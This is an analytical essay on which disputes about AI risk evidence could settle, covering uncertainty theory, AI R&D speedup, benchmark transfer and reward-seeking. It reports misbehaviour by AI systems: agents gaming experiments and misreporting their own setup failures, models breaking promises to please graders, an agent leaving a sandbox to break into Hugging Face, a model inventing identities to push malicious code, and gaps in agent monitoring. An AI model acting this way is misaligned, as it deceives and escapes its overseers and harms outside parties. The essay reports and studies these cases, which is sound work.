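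By the participants' own account, then, no single question on the list would settle their dispute by 2030. The study leaves open whether evidence could settle it, because the participants mostly exchanged existing arguments, and eight weeks of that is a weak test of how they would respond to new facts. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. A clear change of mind was not the usual result, even though some of the projects ran new experiments. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

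### Finding better questions

Rosenberg and colleagues invited readers to propose better cruxes, and there is some evidence that better ones exist. In the conditional trees study, McCaslin and colleagues developed questions by interviewing experts about what would change their minds. To test how informative these questions were, they had eight superforecasters give conditional forecasts on them and on the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the interview-based questions that would resolve in 2030 had, on average, nine times the VOI of the comparison questions. This is a large improvement over a weak baseline, since popular questions aren't chosen for what they reveal about extinction. VOI also does not show whether a question would bring opposing groups closer together.

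Since August 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus has hosted the four most informative near-term questions from McCaslin and colleagues. Visitors can forecast each one and then estimate how likely AI is to reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, both if the event happens and if it does not.

A future study could choose cruxes on which the two sides give very different probabilities, because only those can be expected to narrow the gap. It could ask about combinations of events and describe each event in enough detail that people picture the same thing. It could also record how much people expect to change their minds, then ask them again after the event. If they regularly change their minds more than they predicted, the estimate of 5% understates how much evidence could sway them.

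## Testing whether evidence could settle a crux

Value of information and value of discrimination measure how much people expect an answer to change their views. They don't measure whether anyone could find the answer, or whether another kind of evidence would work better. Judging that requires separating ignorance, which is a lack of knowledge, from reducibility, which depends on what someone can do about that lack. Many definitions merge the two.

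### Ignorance that more data does not remove

Machine learning researchers often define ignorance as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which this definition fails. Someone tosses a coin once and hides the result. A red machine prints 0s and 1s at random, whatever the coin shows. A blue machine always prints 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. You have a long record from the red machine and want to predict what the blue one will print.

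Your probability of a 1 is 50%. This uncertainty is all ignorance rather than chance, because anyone who saw the coin would know the answer. No number of additional records from the red machine, which you have been collecting, can reduce it, but a single printout from the blue machine would remove it completely.

Whether ignorance is reducible therefore depends on the kind of data someone can collect. Young distinguishes three classes of uncertainty: chance, ignorance that more of the same data removes, and ignorance that only a different kind of data removes.

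All three appear if we change the example slightly. Suppose the red machine prints a 1 with probability 0.5 + a, and the blue machine does so with probability q = 0.5 + a + b. The value of a is either −0.1 or 0.1, and a long record from the red machine reveals which. The value of b is either −0.3 or 0.3, and it affects only the blue machine. If all four combinations are equally likely, the variance of the blue machine's next printout divides as follows:

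| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance that more red records remove | 0.1² | 0.01 | 4% |
| Ignorance that only blue records remove | 0.3² | 0.09 | 36% |
| Chance | Average of q(1 − q) | 0.15 | 60% |
| Total | | 0.25 | 100% |

A funder who knew only that ignorance makes up 40% of the variance could not tell which machine to watch, and might pay for many red records to remove 4%.

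Ordinary data sometimes includes a few useful cases. Young shows that the amount of data needed then grows in proportion to how rare they are. If one record in 10,000 came from the blue machine, a set of 1,000 records would have only about a 10% chance of including a record from that machine.

Many programs that choose their own training data are built to request more of the same kind of data when ignorance is high, which in practice applies the definition literally. Young acknowledges that most researchers, if asked, would reject that reading and say "reducible" only means reducible by some data or other. People can still make the same mistake as the programs, for instance by running a benchmark for another year when the dispute is about something it does not measure.

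### How new data can increase ignorance

New data can also turn chance into ignorance. Suppose Ana and Ben each toss a coin out of sight. Seeing Ana's coin would not help you predict Ben's. Then somebody tells you the two coins match. Your probability that Ben's coin shows heads is still 50%, but now you could find out by looking at Ana's. Your total uncertainty hasn't changed, but all of it is now ignorance you can remove. This increase in ignorance is good news because it makes an investigation worthwhile.

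In one of Young's simulations, ignorance about a point outside the range of the data rose by about a quarter as the number of data points grew from 2 to 32. The extra data made the prediction from each possible value of a hidden variable more precise, so it mattered more which value was correct.

More detailed records can have a similar effect. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring more features of each case reduces uncertainty due to chance but can increase uncertainty due to ignorance. If 20 out of 100 AI systems failed a safety test, we would have a fairly good estimate of the overall failure rate. Sorting the systems into 50 types might help explain the failures, but two systems per type would be too few to estimate the failure rate for any one type.

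A study has therefore not necessarily failed if people are less certain after reading it.

### Why agreement can hide ignorance

Engineers often estimate ignorance by training several neural networks on the same task and measuring how much their predictions differ. Young tested this on a version of the original example in which the blue machine prints the correct digit only 90% of the time. In an ensemble that represented the ignorance faithfully, half the networks would give a 10% chance of a 1 and half would give 90%. But a network with no information about the coin scores best, on average, by predicting 50%, and with enough training they all do. The measured disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true ignorance stayed at 0.368.

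Disagreement among the networks can also be far too large. When many solutions fit the data, the spread of predictions depends on how wide a range of random starting values the developer chose, a choice that has nothing to do with the question.

A forecaster's past accuracy does not show whether they lack relevant information or whether they could obtain it. Over many hidden coins, the blue machine prints a 1 half the time, so a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated even if better evidence is obtainable.

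These results apply to human experts only by analogy, because Young's proofs are about statistical models with precisely defined possibilities, and experts are not trained to minimize a known error on a known set of problems. But experts who agree may also all be hedging, and conditional questions like the one about the difficulty of alignment can reveal this. If they all say 20% but would all move to 68% or 4% depending on the answer, they share some ignorance that the right evidence could remove.

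### Dependence on the model and on available information

Whether someone attributes an uncertainty to ignorance or to chance can also change what they expect to happen. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, point out that ignorance can make separate events depend on one another. Suppose ten companies use the same safety technique, and each estimates a 10% risk that it will fail. If the failures are independent accidents, the chance of at least one is 65%, and the chance of all ten is one in ten billion. If the same 10% estimates instead reflect ignorance about whether the technique works at all, there is a 90% chance that it fails at none of the companies and a 10% chance that it fails at all of them.

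Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen let the modeler choose whether to label an uncertainty reducible or irreducible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the label depend on which experiments are available.

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, apply this to the social sciences. Researchers had little success predicting how people's lives would go from ordinary surveys, but newer methods that use administrative records and children's essays are starting to do much better. Yan and Rahal argue that "irreducible" only means irreducible with the information people have now, and that nobody can know whether they have reached the limit. They trace reducible error to poor measurement of the outcome, poor measurement of the inputs, and a poor model connecting the two.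 The role of chance also depends on the question, such as whether someone will have a child or when.

So nobody can prove a crux irreducible. At most, they can say that no known kind of evidence would settle it by a stated date. Even a long period without progress isn't proof. Young shows that if ignorance falls as ordinary data accumulate, the data must be informative, but if ignorance stays flat, the data may be useless or just slow to reduce it. The range for climate sensitivity, for example, narrowed only after 35 years.

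### Questions to ask of any crux

Before funding research on a crux, it is worth asking:

1. Do the two sides predict different observations?
2. Can anyone make the observation, and would the public see it?
3. Would it come before the decision or the harm?
4. Would both sides accept the result?
5. Would making the observation change the outcome?

Each side should write down what it expects to see, with probabilities. They should include observations that people don't usually make, because two people who disagree about the hidden coin still expect the same output from the red machine. If they expect the same result from every possible observation, they may differ over values or the meaning of a word, or they may reject each other's categories. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term "ontological" uncertainty for doubt about whether the categories are adequate, and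 separates it from ignorance about quantities within them.

An observation that only one company can make may settle a crux for its staff but leave everyone else as uncertain as before. Whether evidence would come in time depends on the decision it is meant to inform, so anyone testing a crux has to name that decision and its date.

The two sides should say whether they would accept a result before they know what it is, because it is easy to find fault with a test whose result they dislike. A result that both sides accept can still be wrong. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that pressure to reduce uncertainty can lead to "catastrophic misinformation".

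Some observations change what they are meant to measure. A realistic test of whether an AI system would take an opportunity to escape might give it one. Publishing a result or a forecast can also change the outcome.

### Five classes of crux

The answers sort cruxes into five classes:

| Class | When a crux belongs here | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by current research | Existing systems or records can provide an observation that divides the sides, in time for the decision | How much today's AI speeds up programmers |
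| Settled only by building the system | The sides expect different things only from a system that does not exist yet | Whether an AI far more capable than its developers would obey them |
| Settled only by waiting | The observation depends on events that nobody can bring forward | Whether a financial crisis will cut investment in AI before 2030 |
| Settled by a choice | The answer is whatever some person or institution decides | Whether governments will limit the size of training runs |
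| Not a factual question | No observation would divide the sides | How much weight to give to people not yet born |

A crux still counts as one that current research can settle if the evidence exists but a company keeps it secret, or if one side distrusts whoever collected it. Settling it requires access to the evidence or a referee both sides trust, and more studies of the public data would not help. If the evidence would arrive after the decision, the crux counts as one that only waiting can settle, at least for that decision.

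A government can choose whether to limit training runs, but a company has to wait to find out whether it will. Choices can also reduce the role of chance. In an example from the National Academies, research can establish how often a warning system gives false alarms but not when the next one will come. A better sensor would make false alarms rarer.

The last class needs care because a question can have a true answer that leaves no observable trace, and research cannot help with such a question either.

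### Would a shortage of chips hold back automated AI research?

Suppose AI systems did nearly all the research at a leading company while its supply of chips stayed the same. Some people expect software progress to accelerate anyway, because better AI would keep producing better AI. Others expect it to stall, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. The decision in this example is whether a government should restrict such automation in mid-2027.

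Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the dispute as a single number, the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily research labor can replace computing power. If K is computing power for research, L is research labor by people or AI, and both have equal weight, then effective research effort is

F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

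If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits F however much labor is available. If σ is above 1, there is no limit. With K held at 1, the formula gives:

| Research labor | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |

The two sides predict different observations, but the difference is small until AI multiplies research labor many times. Evidence from a company where AI has only doubled that labor would hardly distinguish 1.33 from 1.46.

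Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of computing power and staff as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 yearly observations from between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58, while an alternative that allows for larger AI models needing larger experiments gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments. The same data thus support opposite answers, depending on the model. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Collecting a few more years of such data might be like collecting more records from the red machine.

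An experiment that cuts computing power could provide better data, because in the formula this reveals as much about σ as adding labor does. A team with a tenth of its usual computing power would achieve 18% of its usual research effort if σ is 0.5, and 43% if σ is 2. A company could run this experiment now by giving randomly chosen teams less computing power for a few months. The results would be imperfect, because teams may need longer to adapt, and the company would need some way to measure their progress.

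Only a few companies could run this experiment at the scale that matters, and the public might never see the results. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Public and private accounts can also differ. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor.

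An experiment that began early in 2027 could probably finish before the decision. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Getting both sides to accept the result would be harder. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier risk report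 and found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR as having observed no bottleneck so far. That should not persuade anyone who expects one, because the two columns of the table start out close together. If Anthropic's computing power was also growing, as Tadepalli's explanation of the acceleration implies, that growth could also have hidden a bottleneck. For the experiment with less computing power, the two sides could agree in advance that a result below 25% favors a bottleneck, a result above 35% counts against one, and anything in between is inconclusive.

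Reducing a few teams' computing power would do little to change the outcome. Automating a whole company's research to see whether it accelerates would start the process in dispute. Publishing the findings also carries some risk, since Anthropic said it redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

The crux therefore needs to be split into three questions. Current research can settle how much today's researchers depend on computing power, if a company runs the experiment and lets outsiders check it. We can settle whether much more capable AI would need fewer experiments only by building it. How many chips a company sets aside for experiments is the company's choice. Even a clear answer about experiments would not show whether automated research would keep accelerating, because there may be other bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several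 possible ones, including human labor, data, and the computing power needed to train and run the AI.

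## Disputes that research can narrow

Current research can narrow four disputes about AI risk: how much AI speeds up AI research, whether high benchmark scores carry over to real work, whether training produces models that pursue reward instead of what their developers want, and whether models can already act dangerously on their own. Researchers and evaluators released new evidence on all four in the second half of 2026, although each includes a part that current research can't address. On a fifth dispute, whether a shortage of chips limits automated research, nobody has yet published the experiment that would provide the best evidence.

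### How much AI speeds up AI research

Some forecasters expected only a small effect in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times, and METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration. Anthropic expected a larger effect. Its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research. In early November, the company said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

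Bot Mutiny reports that METR's investigation inside Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. METR settled on a factor of about 2 and said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

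METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. AI alone would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used to update their timelines. If the true rate were 1.3, the same share would give a factor of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. The assessment makes a small effect less likely but does not rule it out.

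Readers outside Anthropic can't check the 80% because the company redacted METR's reasons for it, along with estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Access to this existing evidence could reduce their ignorance. Public models are a poor substitute for it. Mowshowitz notes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

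Some uncertainty would remain even with access. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remain very unsure how to combine them.

If overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

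1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Better software requires both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, labor must grow by the square of the speedup, which is four to nine times.
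3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labor, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which fits. But the second step depends heavily on labor's assumed share of research output. If that share is two thirds, a threefold speedup requires only 5 times the labor, and if it is one third, 27 times. Under Whitfill and Wu's formula with σ at 0.5, no amount of labor could triple research effort. A tripling would therefore mean either that σ is higher or that Anthropic had more computing power for experiments. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this does not fully answer Tadepalli's objection, which was about computing power for experiments.

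A second estimate is based on the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues this implies an uplift of more than 2 for each researcher, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. As a rough check, suppose research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is one third, eight times the code doubles the output. If AI-written code is twice as long for the same purpose, the uplift falls to about 1.6.

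Direct measurements of people at work give a less certain picture. In a randomized trial by METR (2025), developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, even though they thought the tools were making them faster. The trial used AI from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Still, the gap between the developers' impressions and METR's measurements is a reason for caution about Anthropic's 12. In a note on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) compares the available methods. Trials are carefully controlled but expensive, and their results are hard to translate into the speed of research. Records of everyday use cover many tasks but are subject to selection effects, and survey respondents struggle with complex numerical questions. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report also found that the company had counted a missing survey response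 as a negative one.

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new training technique. It compared their techniques with one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Assessed generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it also slowed training, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

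Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until random variation made their methods look better, which Fable 5 described as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that probably knew the human paper from their training data came closer but still did not match it. This suggests that they have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

These results are compatible with a large speedup. In METR's simpler timeline model, a tenfold uplift requires AI to do 90% of the tasks. The 10% left to people may include the judgment that Epoch's agents lacked. *Technical primer*, published in November by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise says that people still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

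Epoch's test covers a single human technique, so it can't show how often AI would fail at others. Repeating the test with new papers would show this, and Epoch plans to do so. How quickly AI will take over the last tenth of tasks is harder to predict, because their difficulty may only become clear as models attempt them.

### Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

If benchmark gains carry over to real work, models with similar benchmark scores should do about equally well at it, and their performance should rise along with their scores. If companies have mostly tuned their models to tests, performance at real work should improve more slowly than scores, or unevenly. Employers can check this now by giving models tasks whose results they already know how to judge.

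In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

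Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing rather than a fault in its own setup.

In November Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

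The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index but are 17 points apart on its work tasks, so the index leaves out something that matters for work. But scores on the two can also rise together. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, up from Fable 5.1's 166 in October. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude's score on the work tasks rose by 17 points in about a month, while the score of OpenAI's best model did not change.

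How much progress one sees also depends on the measure. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. By that measure little had changed in November. But a pass requires everything to be right at once. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
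|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |

Real requirements are not independent, but the table shows how steady improvement on each one can look like no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. Epoch has already seen one such change. It removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step.

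METR's developer study found a similar gap between test results and real use. When METR gave a few of the study's programming tasks to an AI agent, the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review. A benchmark that relies on automated tests would have counted that code as a success.

Epoch's tasks come from one small research organization, so the results may not apply to other jobs. Other employers could cheaply repeat the test every few months to see whether AI's performance on real work is catching up. The results would not show how much of the economy AI will change, because that also depends on whether firms reorganize around it.

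### Whether training produces models that seek reward

Companies train models with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. One side expects this to produce models that do what their developers intend. The other expects many models to learn to pursue the score itself, or some other goal, because this also earns high scores. The two kinds behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so more ordinary tests can't distinguish them, just as more records from Young's red machine wouldn't help. Distinguishing them requires a situation in which what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want.

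Reward-seeking is easily confused with reward-hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but does the work honestly because it expects the grader to notice cheating. The model seeks reward without hacking it, and a developer who looked only at the result would see nothing wrong.

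Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believes so that the grader's rewards conflicted with the developer's preferences. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that ignores what the grader rewards should not break more promises just because it believes the grader rewards finishing the task.

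The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which focused on abilities and did not include safety training.

| Version | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In 14 coding tests, the researchers used harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Later versions again sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied by test. The models' behavior changed comparatively little over the run when the conflict didn't involve the grader. This suggests that training made the models more responsive to graders in particular, not to instructions in general. A separate open model trained to cheat shifted toward the grader's preference by an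 average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The invented documents were necessary because a capable model may realize it is being tested when its instructions describe the conflict. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models saying they should side with users because graders would reward it. A reward-seeking model may therefore look well behaved on a test of reward-seeking if it can recognize the test.

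The evidence is limited because OpenAI's released models go through safety training, which might reduce the tendency or only hide it, and because all the o3 results come from a single run. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning of this kind makes a model seek reward. It does not refute the original result, because it was a project for a training course and Olmo may have had much less reinforcement learning than o3.

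Researchers have also begun to explain when the tendency should spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from four organizations, introduces a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Apollo Research, where most of them work, argues that such measurements would give people common ground for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, for a similar purpose. In its simplest form, if a share p of a model's outputs has some trait, and training gives outputs with the trait a weight of w₁ and the others a weight of w₀, then

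Change in p = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / average weight

Suppose 20% of outputs have a trait and get a weight of 1.2, while the others get 1. After one round of training, the trait's share rises to 23%. If only 1% have the trait, the share rises to 1.2%, and if none do, it stays at zero. The trait can spread this way even if the grader doesn't reward the trait itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports a small simulation that rewarded only the quality of an action. An unrewarded trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated.

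Researchers can narrow the dispute about reward-seeking by measuring, early in a training run, how common the trait is and how closely it correlates with reward. Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favor strategies that work in many situations, including reward-seeking. A company could test this by training two copies of a model, one on a narrow set of tasks and the other on a varied set.

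These experiments do not show whether models acquire hidden goals. A model may pursue reward for its own sake, or it may please graders only to protect some other goal until nobody can correct it. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure does not distinguish the two, because both kinds of model respond to the grader while it is present. They would behave differently once the grader lost its power over them, but that is difficult to observe safely in a highly capable model. People may be able to settle this part of the dispute only by building the system.

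### Whether dangerous autonomous abilities have appeared

The best convergent crux in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The concerned participants thought this much more likely than the skeptics did. Evaluators and developers have since reported several related abilities, though not all three together.

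Some of the clearest changes are in computer security. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the model's abilities as "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below that level for AI self-improvement. By September, OpenAI said its Astra model had crossed the company's higher "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, according to *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* (Linford, 2026). OpenAI assigned these ratings itself, using thresholds it wrote.

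Incidents are a different kind of evidence. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one from July, when an OpenAI agent left a supposedly isolated security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had loosened the agent's usual restrictions to see what it could do. Bot Mutiny reports another from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of harm outside the test.

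A skeptic can reasonably reply that both models were carrying out tasks people had given them, under unusual conditions, and that neither tried to copy itself or escape control permanently. But the incidents are still evidence against the claim that models can't act effectively beyond the limits their testers set. A person who expected dangerous behavior to require many separate breakthroughs should now expect it to require fewer.

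Measuring what models can do is also becoming harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a main conclusion of METR's November update on public models. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR chose to analyze the runs. OpenAI also had to approve the published account, so readers depend on the company as well as the evaluator.

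The tests behind current reassurances about the most capable models are weak. In an October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July. But it based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Bot Mutiny reports that in a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use.

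Doubts about detection matter because a clean result is less informative when the test is more likely to miss a problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would seriously undermine its developers if it could. If the company's tests would catch such a model 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to 2.4%. If they would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 15%. Two people who read the same clean result can therefore reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of six because they disagree about how often the tests would catch such a model.

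Research can reduce disagreement about how well methods for detecting faults in AI models work. Developers can plant known faults in test models, or let outsiders attack a monitoring system, and count how many of the faults or attacks are detected. The results show how well the methods work on faults and attacks that people thought to try, but they are weaker evidence about a model that hides its faults in ways nobody has imagined.

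METR relied most on the argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough. If abilities keep improving quickly, that argument will stop applying, perhaps before anyone has validated a replacement.

### What resolved forecasts show about the two camps

If evidence reduces disagreement, forecasts that have already resolved should have narrowed the dispute about AI risk. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, partly tests this. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast first alone and then in teams, with incentives to persuade one another. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups, and the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI remained about eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

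The institute's 2025 scoring of short-term questions showed that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On average, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. If those forecasts came from two rival theories about the speed of AI progress, the result would multiply the odds favoring the experts' theory over the other by 3.7.

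Neither group was clearly more accurate across all the questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons. People who put the risk of extinction high had not forecast the first three years noticeably better or worse than those who put it low. A few dozen questions can reveal only a strong relationship between accuracy and risk estimates, so a weak one may exist. But this record does not show that either camp deserves more trust about 2100.

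In Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts about AI alone, the groups did differ in accuracy. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the figure was already $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but models reached 94% in September.

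For questions about benchmarks or revenue over the next year or two, this record is a reason to give more weight to people who expected fast progress. It gives less support to company leaders' views on risk. Their inside information about their own products helps with short forecasts, but they have a commercial interest in how dangerous people think those products are. The record also covers only eighteen months, in which nearly all the surprises were in the same direction. A forecaster who always expects faster progress than everyone else would have done well in this period and could do badly in the next.

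### Agreement on timelines without agreement on catastrophe

Some groups seem to have moved closer together on AI timelines. In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The panels and questions were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. The gap between these groups and the forecasters who expect AGI soonest, such as the AI Futures Project, has not clearly narrowed, because the AI Futures Project also moved its dates earlier in 2026.

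Closer agreement on timelines would do little to settle the dispute about catastrophe. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics and the concerned participants both thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, then

Chance of catastrophe = chance of powerful AI × chance of catastrophe if it exists

Dividing their final estimates of 20% and 0.12% by 90% gives about 22% and 0.13% for the second factor. If new evidence convinced both groups that powerful AI was certain, their estimates would rise to those numbers, and one would still be about 170 times the other. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from what they expect powerful AI to do, and a mathematics medal or a revenue figure has little bearing on that.

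Timing can still affect the second factor, since an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. The median LEAP expert's estimate of the risk is five times as high if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030 as it is if AI remains only a capable assistant. News of faster progress gives such a person reason to worry more, but it doesn't give one to a skeptic who expects institutions to adapt at any speed, so the two could disagree more after hearing the same news.

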